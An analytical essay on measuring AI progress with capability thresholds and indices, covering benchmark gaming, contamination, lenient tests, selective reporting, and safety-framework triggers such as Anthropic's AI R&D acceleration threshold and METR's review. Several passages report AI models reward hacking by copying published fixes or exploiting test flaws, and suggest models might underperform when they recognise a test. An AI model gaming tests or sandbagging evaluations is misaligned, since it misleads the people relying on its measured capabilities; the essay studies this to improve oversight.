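Many capabilities have no numerical scale for spacing out thresholds, so in January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra set a low and a high threshold in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of passing each low threshold by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of passing each high one, so she expected it to pass about four low thresholds and one high one. She published interim verdicts in August (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

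| Area | Low bar | August | High bar | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | met | *Slay the Spire 2*, as well as a top player | not met |
| Logistics | birthday party for about 20 | unclear | wedding with 100 guests | not met |
| Video | coherent 4-minute video | close | film of over 10 minutes that could pass for a festival entry | not met |
| Making games | two-hour visual novel of low quality | probably met | ten-hour text adventure as good as a classic | not met |
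| Mathematics | hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | met | paper fit for a top journal, from scratch | ambiguous |

The low bars alone would give a count of about 3 of 5, and the high bars alone 0 or 1 of 5. Someone with only the high list might have concluded in August that AI had done almost nothing new all year. Using both lists is more informative because it shows that AI plays Pokémon but not *Slay the Spire 2* at the required level. Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

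In January, the threshold for *Slay the Spire 2* was a win rate comparable to a top player's. The August version changed this to the win rate of a top player who has played for 50 hours, which may be easier to match. The best result Cotra found was far below both, so the change didn't affect the verdict, but it could have in a closer case.

She also thought she had set the two video thresholds too close together. Anything that meets the higher one more or less meets the lower one, so her January forecasts of 80% for the lower and 20% for the higher implied a 60% chance that AI would end the year between them. By August she suspected that most of the difficulty of making a ten-minute film lies in making four coherent minutes. If so, AI will probably meet both thresholds at nearly the same time, and counting both is little better than counting one threshold twice.

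The problem with the mathematics thresholds was harder to foresee. An olympiad problem takes a gifted teenager a few hours, and a paper for a top journal can take a professional mathematician years, so the two thresholds looked far apart in January. Several AI systems got perfect scores on the July olympiad, and by August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions. The remaining doubt about the higher threshold was whether the agents could write up their results well enough to publish.

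## Gaming thresholds and gaming indices

Three parties can distort a measure of AI progress. A developer can train a system on the test, choose how to run it and decide which results to publish. The person who writes a threshold list can pick thresholds that AI is about to reach, or ones it can't reach. The organisation behind an index can change its benchmarks, weights or reference points. All of this can happen without bad faith, since test questions often get into training data by accident and an index may need new benchmarks because the old ones have saturated.

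A count of thresholds passed, unlike an average, gives developers an incentive to focus on tests where their model falls just short. Suppose a list has four tests, each with a threshold of 80%, and a model scores 85%, 75%, 70% and 40%. Its developer has time to add 15 percentage points in total. The average will rise by 3.75 points however the developer distributes them. But if the developer adds 5 points to the second test and 10 to the third, the count rises from 1 of 4 to 3 of 4. Adding points to the other two tests wouldn't change the count.

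### Schools and hospitals

American schools faced the same choice, but among pupils rather than tests. No Child Left Behind judged schools by how many pupils were proficient, so a school gained more from helping a pupil just below the cut score than one far below it. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) compared Chicago pupils who took an exam just after the law came in with similar pupils who took it before, when less depended on the result, and did the same for a 1996 reform in the district. After both reforms, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle, but not among the weakest. The cut score varied between grades and years, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention towards pupils near whichever one applied.

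From January 2005, 98% of patients in English emergency departments had to leave the department within four hours, whether they were admitted, transferred or sent home. Locker and Mason (2005), in *Analysis of the distribution of time that patients spend in emergency departments*, found a spike in departures just before the limit.

A larger follow-up by Mason and colleagues (2011), summarised in the review *Emergency department crowding*, covered 735,588 visits to 15 hospitals over four years. The share of patients who left within four hours rose 12.4 percentage points, from 83.9% to 96.3%. The share who left in the last 20 minutes before the limit rose from 4.7% to 8.4%, which accounts for 30% of that gain, although 20 minutes is only a twelfth of four hours. After statistical adjustment, the total length of a visit grew by 8.6 minutes. For admitted patients it grew by 30 minutes, though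 the review reports that their median stay fell by 25 minutes, so it is hard to say whether they were better off.

National data for 2007–08, described in Straight Statistics' *Whiling away the hours in A&E*, show that some hospital trusts treated most patients quickly and had no surge near the deadline, while others treated a substantial share in the last ten minutes. A threshold list for AI is too short to show a clear spike, but it would be suspicious if most of its thresholds were met by only a point or two.

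### Leaked questions

Contamination means that a system has seen the test material before the test, usually because the questions or answers were in its training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for contamination in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which would add 6.2 percentage points to a score on a 500-task benchmark.

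Even if a model remembers a task, memory may not explain its score. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) separates three questions that are often confused: whether the solutions were available for training, whether the system could reach them during the test, and whether the testing software itself revealed them. It also warns that gaps between scores can have causes other than memorisation. People chose the tasks in SWE-bench Verified for being clearly specified, so models may do better on them than on similar tasks without having memorised anything.

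If leaked test questions raise one of ten benchmark scores by 10 points, the average rises by 1 point. The count rises by one threshold or not at all, depending on whether that benchmark's threshold lies within those 10 points. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, the chance of that is 10%, so the expected rise in the share of thresholds met is also 1 point. Accidental leaks therefore make a count more erratic than an average, but no more inflated in the long run. Deliberate training on leaked questions is a bigger problem for a count, because the developer can choose the tests where the model is just short of the threshold.

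In a latent index, the effect of an inflated score depends on the benchmark's slope. On Epoch's figures, a small inflation on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) should move a model's estimate about 2.6 times as far as the same inflation on WeirdML (slope 0.08), if the two are equally noisy. If every model has seen the questions, the fit will mostly lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty, and the models' estimates will barely change. But models trained before a benchmark came out can't have seen it, so leaks mainly help newer models, and some of that gain appears in the index as progress. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that leaked questions also separate models less well. That should flatten the benchmark's slope and reduce its influence, partly correcting the error.

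### Tests that accept wrong answers

Coding benchmarks usually run a fixed set of tests on each program a model submits, and the tests may check only part of what the task requires. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for these gaps. An AI agent reads the task, writes new tests for requirements the submission may have missed, and keeps only those that the benchmark's reference solution passes. A second agent then checks that each new test covers only what the task requires.

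They applied this to five benchmarks, on which leading models had made 8,862 attempts and passed 4,487 times. Of the passes, 1,545 broke a requirement of the task, and excluding these cuts the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. In one case, the official tests checked only that a compressed file was shorter than another, so the submission passed by cutting off the end of the file, which made it impossible to open.

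The corrected figure is probably too low, because Yao and colleagues rechecked passes but not failures, and some tests reject good programs. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found both tests that accept bad programs and tests that reject good ones. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so models must have been passing some of the broken ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random tasks, found that lenient tests were the most common fault and that one task's tests accepted only incorrect programs.

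Even a program that does what the tests are meant to check may not be good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified. METR notes that the models had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human programmer would.

Lenient tests distort a threshold count more than a ranking. The pooled success rate in the TestJack study would meet a 50% threshold before the correction and fall well below it afterwards. If lenient tests help all models about equally, the models' order doesn't change, and a latent index only gives the benchmark a lower difficulty estimate.

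But newer models seem to benefit more. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports tests by Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. (Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without doing what it was meant to test.) On SWE-bench Pro, 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes came from finding the published fix rather than working it out. Cursor then cut off access to such fixes and ran the models again. These are the results on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual:

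| Model | Usual conditions | Strict conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Gain | 14.8 points | 6.0 points |

More than half of the apparent progress disappeared under the strict conditions. Those conditions also blocked legitimate uses of the web, so they may have understated the newer model's ability. Still, a count, an average and a latent index would all have overstated the improvement between these two models.

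An advantage of an index is that it can show when one score is out of line with the rest. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI developer Poolside, describes a training run in which a model's score on SWE-bench Pro improved by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump, so the company investigated and found that the model was exploiting a flaw in the test. In an index of ten equally weighted benchmarks, the jump would have added only a point or two to the average, but the new score would have met a 60% threshold outright.

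### Publishing the best attempt

Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers, let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller company with its own models on the site.

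The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much luck affected the ratings. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The confidence intervals were about ±20 points, which suggests a standard error of about 10. With 27 identical copies, the best would therefore score about 20 points too high on average. Meta's versions weren't identical, so picking the best could also produce a real improvement. The paper is inconsistent about the total gain, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

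This kind of selection also affects a threshold more than an average. Suppose each benchmark score has a random error of 3 percentage points. A developer who tries 27 equally good versions and picks the best on one benchmark gains about 6 points there, which may be enough to cross a threshold. Picking the version with the best average over ten benchmarks gains only about 2 points, because the errors partly cancel. If the developer can publish a different version's score for each benchmark, the average also rises by about 6 points.

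A developer can also leave out whole benchmarks. This can't raise a threshold count, since a missing score meets no threshold, but it can raise a latent index. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) notes that the method behind Epoch's index uses incomplete sets of scores, some reported by outside parties. Suppose a model would score around 50% on ten benchmarks with slopes of 0.1, and its scores scatter by 10 points. If the developer publishes only the five scores that are highest relative to expectations, those scores will be about 7.4 points too high on average. This adds about 3 points to the model's index, equivalent to more than two months of progress at the recent pace. Epoch limits the problem by running many of the tests itself.

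### How many tests a developer has to train on

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, worked out how many tests a developer would need to include in training to put a given model at the top of a ranking. They treated tests as voters and models as candidates, so that training on a test is like bribing a voter. On a collection of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, the typical model needed this many:

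| Ranking rule | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Average score | 13 of 24 |
| Median score | 12 of 24 |
| Mean win rate | 22 of 24 |

A model's mean win rate is the share of other models it beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. A made-up example helps explain why it is harder to rig than an average score. Suppose the leader scores 70% on every task and beats 95% of models, while our model scores 40% and beats half of them. Training on a task raises our model to 100% on both measures for that task. Its average score passes the leader's after it trains on 13 tasks, but its mean win rate does so only after 22. Each trained task puts our model 30 points ahead of the leader on score but only 5 points ahead on win rate, so it needs more of them to offset the tasks where it still trails.

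Gaming one test has a similarly limited effect on a threshold count, since even a perfect score adds only one. But a model close to the leader can still catch up by training on a few tests. If it meets 6 of 10 thresholds and the leader meets 8, it can tie by training on two of the tests it fails.

### Changing an index

The organisation behind an index can change the ranking even if no model changes. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its Coding Agent Index with DeepSWE, because some models had been copying solutions. OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's agent with Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI's agent had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro. Because the index weights its three tests equally, the 11-point rise implies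 a score of about 64 on DeepSWE.

Artificial Analysis had a good reason for the change, as it did for the Intelligence Index's new basket. But by October it had replaced DeepSWE too. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists eight versions of the index between May and November, so a threshold of "75 on the Coding Agent Index" would have meant something different almost every month.

A model's rank in an index also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. *BenchScope* (2026) recalculated a six-benchmark ranking with 10,000 random sets of weights. The leader changed in 38% of the trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. Dropping one benchmark that mostly duplicated another moved the original leader to fourth place.

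The method of combining the scores can matter even more when the scores are uneven. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) compares ways of ranking ten countries by sustainable wellbeing. One country, with a high income and almost the worst possible environmental score, came first under a method that sets weights from statistical patterns in the data, but last or nearly last under most methods that don't let a strength make up for a weakness.

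A latent index also depends on its reference models. Epoch's index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If leaked questions made the gap between them look 10% larger than it is, every other gap on the scale would shrink by about 9%, and a model that belonged at 170 would appear at about 166. Thresholds in native units don't have this weakness, because the length of a 1-hour task doesn't depend on how other models score.

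### Choosing convenient thresholds

Someone who wants AI progress to look fast can set each threshold just above the current record. On the made-up tests from earlier, the best mathematics score in June 2025 was 62%, so a threshold of 65% would have been very likely to be crossed. Pre-registration doesn't prevent this, because the thresholds are still fixed in advance. Barnett's MATH threshold shows that a threshold can also be too easy by mistake, when the benchmark is easier than its reputation suggests.

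Someone who wants progress to look slow can choose thresholds that no honest system could meet. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that the faulty tasks OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that fails all of those tasks and passes the rest scores 83.6%, which is below a 90% threshold. In practice, some models will guess or remember what the faulty tests require, so the systems that meet the threshold could be the ones it should exclude. The true share of faulty tasks may be higher, since OpenAI audited only 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed.

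Readers can detect both tricks if each entry includes the best score on the day of publication and the writer's estimate of the chance that AI will meet the threshold by the deadline. If someone publishes ten thresholds and gives each a 95% chance, a count of nine shouldn't impress anyone. The writer could still lie about the estimates, but outside forecasters can provide their own. Knowing how many lists the writer has made also helps, because someone with five lists can quote the one that turned out best.

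### When it pays to stay below

Developers benefit from crossing some thresholds, but they have an incentive to stay below those that bring new obligations. French labour rules become much stricter at 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) found an unusually large number of firms just below that size. An AI developer whose safety commitments take effect at a certain score has a similar incentive to keep its model's score just below that level, for example by testing the model with weak tools or too few attempts. A model might also deliberately underperform if it recognises the test. A score slightly below such a threshold therefore deserves as much scrutiny as one slightly above a threshold that brings good publicity.

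### Private tests and outside testers

The most obvious defence against leaks is to keep the questions private. OpenAI recommends this after its experience with SWE-bench Verified, and points to its own GDPval benchmark, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers mark the results. This is expensive. Secrecy also doesn't fix tests that accept wrong answers, and can make them harder to find because outsiders can't inspect them.

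Private questions also don't stay entirely private once a tester sends them to a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer receives them. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Chatbot Arena. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in one model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Testers can address this by using each private question for a limited time, or by running the model on machines that the developer can't see.

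Outside testing deals better with selective reporting, as long as the tester publishes every result. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena forbid companies from withdrawing scores and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. They also want it to announce which models it removes, because they found that it had stopped showing 205 of 243 models without saying so. Outside testers can also look for cheating. Artificial Analysis has AI models review successful attempts on two of its three coding tests, gives zero to those that cheated, and publishes how often this happened. Some of the reviewers are Anthropic models, and Anthropic's models are also in the ranking, so occasional human checks would be worthwhile.

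Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version of their audit, which examined a random sample of attempts and reused the new tests on the rest. On three benchmarks, it caught 72.4% of the faulty passes for 15.4% of the cost of the full audit.

New questions are the best protection against memorisation, and annual contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad supply them for free. But the difficulty varies from year to year, so a threshold of "five of six problems" is harder to reach in some years than in others. A latent index can adjust for this if enough models take both years' exams. With a threshold list, the only way to adjust is to go back to comparing models with people who took the same exam.

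Testers can also keep the timing of a test secret. In March 2003, the British government measured emergency departments against the four-hour limit during a single week. The departments knew the week in advance, and many made strenuous efforts for it. AI developers would find it harder to prepare for unannounced tests of whatever model the public is using.

### Secret thresholds and public pre-registration

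Pre-registration requires publishing the thresholds, which lets developers aim for them. Hiding the thresholds would prevent this. A developer who thinks a hidden threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100% would expect each extra point in the score to raise the chance of passing by one percentage point, whatever the current score. The incentive would then be the same as under an average.

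Cryptography lets an author keep the thresholds secret and later prove that they haven't changed. The author writes the list, adds a long random string, and publishes a short digital fingerprint of the file. Changing even one digit of a threshold would change the fingerprint, so when the author releases the file two years later, anyone can check that it is the original. The random string stops people from working out the thresholds by trying likely numbers. An author could still register fingerprints for several lists and reveal only the most convenient one, so an independent body should record how many fingerprints each author registers.

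The bigger problem with a secret list is that nobody can criticise it. Daniel Litt improved the mathematics task in the Marcus–Brundage bet because he could read it, and readers of a public list might notice a broken benchmark before it matters. Thresholds also stay secret only until the author reveals them, so a list that reports a count every six months would need a new set each time.

For most lists, it is probably better to publish the thresholds and keep the questions private. A developer who knows that the threshold is 80% can still concentrate on that test, but if the questions are new and the marking is sound, the easiest way to reach it may be to build a model that is better at the task. A few hidden thresholds on the same benchmarks would help detect targeting. If scores cluster a point or two above the public thresholds but not above the hidden ones, developers are probably aiming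 at the public ones.

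## Thresholds that trigger safety measures

Thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks are supposed to change what a company does, whereas those on a scorecard only record progress. A framework names a dangerous capability, describes how the company will test for it, and lists the measures the company will take if a model has it, such as better protection against theft or a delayed release. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the leading developers promised to set such thresholds. METR later compared twelve published policies. It found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

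The total count hardly matters for choosing safety measures. A model that crosses only one of ten thresholds, the one for help with biological weapons, still needs full protection against that danger.

Developers also can't wait until they are sure a model is dangerous, because overlooking a real danger is usually much worse than guarding against one that isn't there. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3, a set of stricter protections, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic could not rule out that the model could help novices build biological weapons, though it had not shown that it could. A safety framework therefore needs a third verdict besides "met" and "missed", for thresholds that a model has not been shown to meet but might.

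### Research tasks in native units

AI that speeds up AI research is a more general danger, because each new model would arrive sooner, leaving less time to test it or build defences. From October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two conditions for this, which the company later split into separate thresholds. The lower one was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The higher one was a "dramatic acceleration", meaning two years of progress in one year, measured at the average pace from 2018 to 2024.

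Anthropic measured that pace in effective computing, which combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency. It estimated normal growth at about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress would multiply effective computing by roughly 1,000 (35 × 35 = 1,225).

To test for the lower threshold, Anthropic gave its models small research tasks and estimated how long a skilled person would need to reach a certain result on each. Here are four of the tasks, with results for Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025) from its system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model.

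| Task | Threshold | Equivalent human work | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times as fast | 4 to 8 hours | 16.5 times (met) |
| Speed up low-level code for AI chips | 300 times as fast | 40 hours | 252 times |
| Forecast a series of measurements | squared error below 5.3 | 40 hours | 5.71 |
| Write a compiler for a new programming language | passes 90% of the harder tests | 40 hours | 69.4% |

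In May 2025, Opus 4 reached only about 2.9 times on the first task, so AI went from missing that threshold to far exceeding it in six months.

Meeting one of these thresholds didn't trigger anything by itself. A model that can't do a few hours of research work surely can't replace a researcher, but a model that can do it may still be unable to pick a worthwhile question or stick with it for a month. The tests could therefore rule the capability out but not confirm it. Such a test loses most of its value once models pass its threshold, even if their scores can still rise. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times on the training task in April 2026, but that is little better than a score of 16.5 as evidence of whether it could replace a researcher.

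When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it already described its AI research tests as close to saturation, so it relied more on asking its staff. Those who used the model heavily estimated that AI had multiplied their productivity by a median of about two and a mean of more than three, but none thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

METR (2026) reviewed a similar argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it didn't adequately support the company's conclusion about automated research. The staff survey was small, its questions were not detailed enough, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated all of it. This objection applies to the threshold as well as the evidence, since a company's progress could already be accelerating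 while its AI was still below the "replaces a researcher" threshold.

In biology tests from the same period, Anthropic measured how much a model's help improved the scores of experts' laboratory protocols. Scores improved by a factor of 1.82 with Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5, the latter just under a pre-registered threshold of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues note that these trials were small and that Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so the rise and the later decline could both be noise. Opus 4.6 might also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

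### From tasks to a slope

By April 2026 Anthropic had changed both the threshold and the main test. Version 3.2 of its policy sets the threshold at the point where "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The baseline is the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

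The doubling refers to the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. If effective compute grows 9-fold in a normal year, it grows 81-fold in a year at double the rate. Doubling the amount of research work may not be enough to achieve that.

Anthropic measures progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. The company fits one straight line to its models' scores before a certain date and another to those after it, then compares the slopes:

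slope ratio = points per year after the break / points per year before the break

Suppose a developer's best model scores 140 in January 2025, 147 in July 2025, 154 in January 2026 and 168 in July 2026. The slope is 14 points a year until January 2026 and 28 afterwards, a ratio of 2. But Epoch's margin of error for recent models is about 3 points either way, and an error of that size in the last score would mean the true ratio is as low as 1.6 or as high as 2.4. Another six months at the same pace would narrow this range to 1.8 to 2.2, but by then the developer would have been at its threshold for a year.

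The ratio also depends on where the analyst puts the break. If the second line starts in July 2025 instead of January 2026, its slope is 21 points a year and the ratio drops to 1.5.

Anthropic's scores had been rising by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out soon afterwards, was only 1 point above the earlier trend. This didn't lower the slope ratio, because Anthropic calculates the ratio only from models that score higher than all its earlier ones.

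### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold and invited METR to examine the claim, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) By the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development.

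METR ran its study from mid-August to late October and published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The AI Futures Project used the study in its November forecasts. METR's researchers saw internal benchmark scores, records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their main conclusions at length.

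METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The 1.9-fold speed-up mentioned earlier is the ratio of slopes on Anthropic's index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Much of the evidence for a lasting change came from models the public has never used. An outsider with only public scores would have had a much weaker case, because one could argue from those scores that Mythos Preview was a single jump, after which the old pace resumed. An earlier Anthropic system card put the ratio at about 1.7, and newer internal models raised it to 1.9. Three unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

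METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. Its estimate that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80%, is harder to check. Staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If those reports were accurate, a 12-fold gain in productivity came with only a 2-fold gain in progress. People probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and some parts of research may not speed up when researchers become more productive. METR also found the reports difficult to interpret.

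Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the missing parts. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the part of the threshold about causes.

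### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Ajeya Cotra, whose METR colleagues did the study, concluded from their report that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but he left the question of whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold to a later report on the company's position under its policy. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR had also reviewed public and private versions of the August risk report and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration".

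The answer depends on how one reads "double the rate". The pace is 1.9 times what it was before October 2025, just short of double. But the policy compares progress with what the company would expect without significant AI help. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old one (1 + 0.2 × 0.9), and the actual pace is only 1.6 times that.

But the policy also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident. If the pace keeps rising, the ratio will soon exceed 2 however it is interpreted. Cotra's interpretation therefore seems better for a safety policy. The policy includes expected progress so that Anthropic can prepare before the doubling arrives, and the difference between 1.9 and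 2 is far smaller than the measurement error.

The baseline matters even more than the wording. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, and Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its own index to April 2024. If Anthropic's models followed the same pattern, their current pace is about 3.6 times the pace before 2024 (1.9 × 1.9). With a baseline from 2018 to 2024, as in the older policy, they could therefore have crossed the threshold much earlier. The comparison isn't exact, because that policy measured effective compute rather than index points.

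On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Amodei called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. A threshold matters when a company would rather keep going, since the company doesn't need one to take precautions it already wants to take.

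### One rule for several companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds but define them differently. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes a model that produces a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. That gives a clear unit of time, but OpenAI has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a generational improvement. Google DeepMind's threshold is "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates", which includes no number.

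Anterola and colleagues tried to turn Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds into one rule that outsiders could check. They first compared how much extra progress each threshold implies. Progress at twice the normal rate for a year adds one extra year of normal progress. Progress at five times the normal rate for m months adds 4m/12 extra years, which equals one year when m is 3. Their proposed minimum is therefore progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months.

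They suggest measuring it with Epoch's index. Let C₁ and C₂ be the scores of two of a company's frontier models, with release dates t₁ and t₂ at least three months apart. Let r₀ be the normal slope during a fixed baseline period. The company crosses the threshold if

(C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁) ≥ 5r₀

The baseline has to stay fixed. If it moved forward every year, a steady acceleration would raise the trend along with the new scores, and the ratio might never reach 5.

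The paper applies the rule to Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of the index:

| Comparison | Change in score | Days | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 122 to 138 | 357 | 16.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 145 to 161 | 134 | 43.6 |

Mythos Preview's ratio of 2.7 is well below the fivefold threshold. It is above Anthropic's own number of 2, but it covers only four months rather than a full year. With Anthropic's longer trend of 13.6 points a year, the ratio would be 3.2.

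The rule is also easy to avoid by delaying a release, because the calculation uses release dates. If Anthropic had released the same model 61 days later, the ratio would have fallen from 2.7 to 1.8. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model became available inside the company, but that may require an audit.

A fivefold threshold also misses a lot of slower acceleration. A company that moved at four times the normal rate for a whole year would gain three extra years of progress without crossing it. Anterola and colleagues intend the rule as a minimum that every company could accept, and companies could set stricter rules. They also point out that the jump that takes a new model across the threshold happens before that model can help with research, so the next jump may be larger.

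An automatic rule based on the index also can't identify what caused the acceleration. The paper suggests checking whether computing power or other inputs changed at the same time. It adds that much faster progress may call for more precautions whatever the cause, because other dangers would also arrive sooner. That is a good reason to drop the causal condition from the trigger and consider the cause only when choosing the response.

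For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues start from expected harm instead of an index. Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success. In one of their illustrative calculations, 80 million phishing attempts a year, with a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, cause $80 billion of damage. AI could raise any of the three numbers. As evidence of cyberattack capability, they use a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, because outsiders can verify whether a model completes all of it. They found no comparable test for biological weapons, so they proposed no working threshold for them.

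### Perplexity as a common measure

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure for shared limits. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to that average. Lower is better for both.

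Pachocki reported results on OpenAI's internal code. The last column converts them to the geometric mean of p, which is roughly the typical probability a model gives to the right token.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

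He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measures, and not to cross it until they have made a specific improvement in monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in an essay called *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Their proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people could rise as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow.

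OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). But OpenAI didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out.

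Perplexity is a native unit because it comes from one test on one set of text, but native units can be hard to interpret. Unlike "completes a 32-step network attack", "reaches 0.70" doesn't describe something a model can do. Pachocki accepts that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level.

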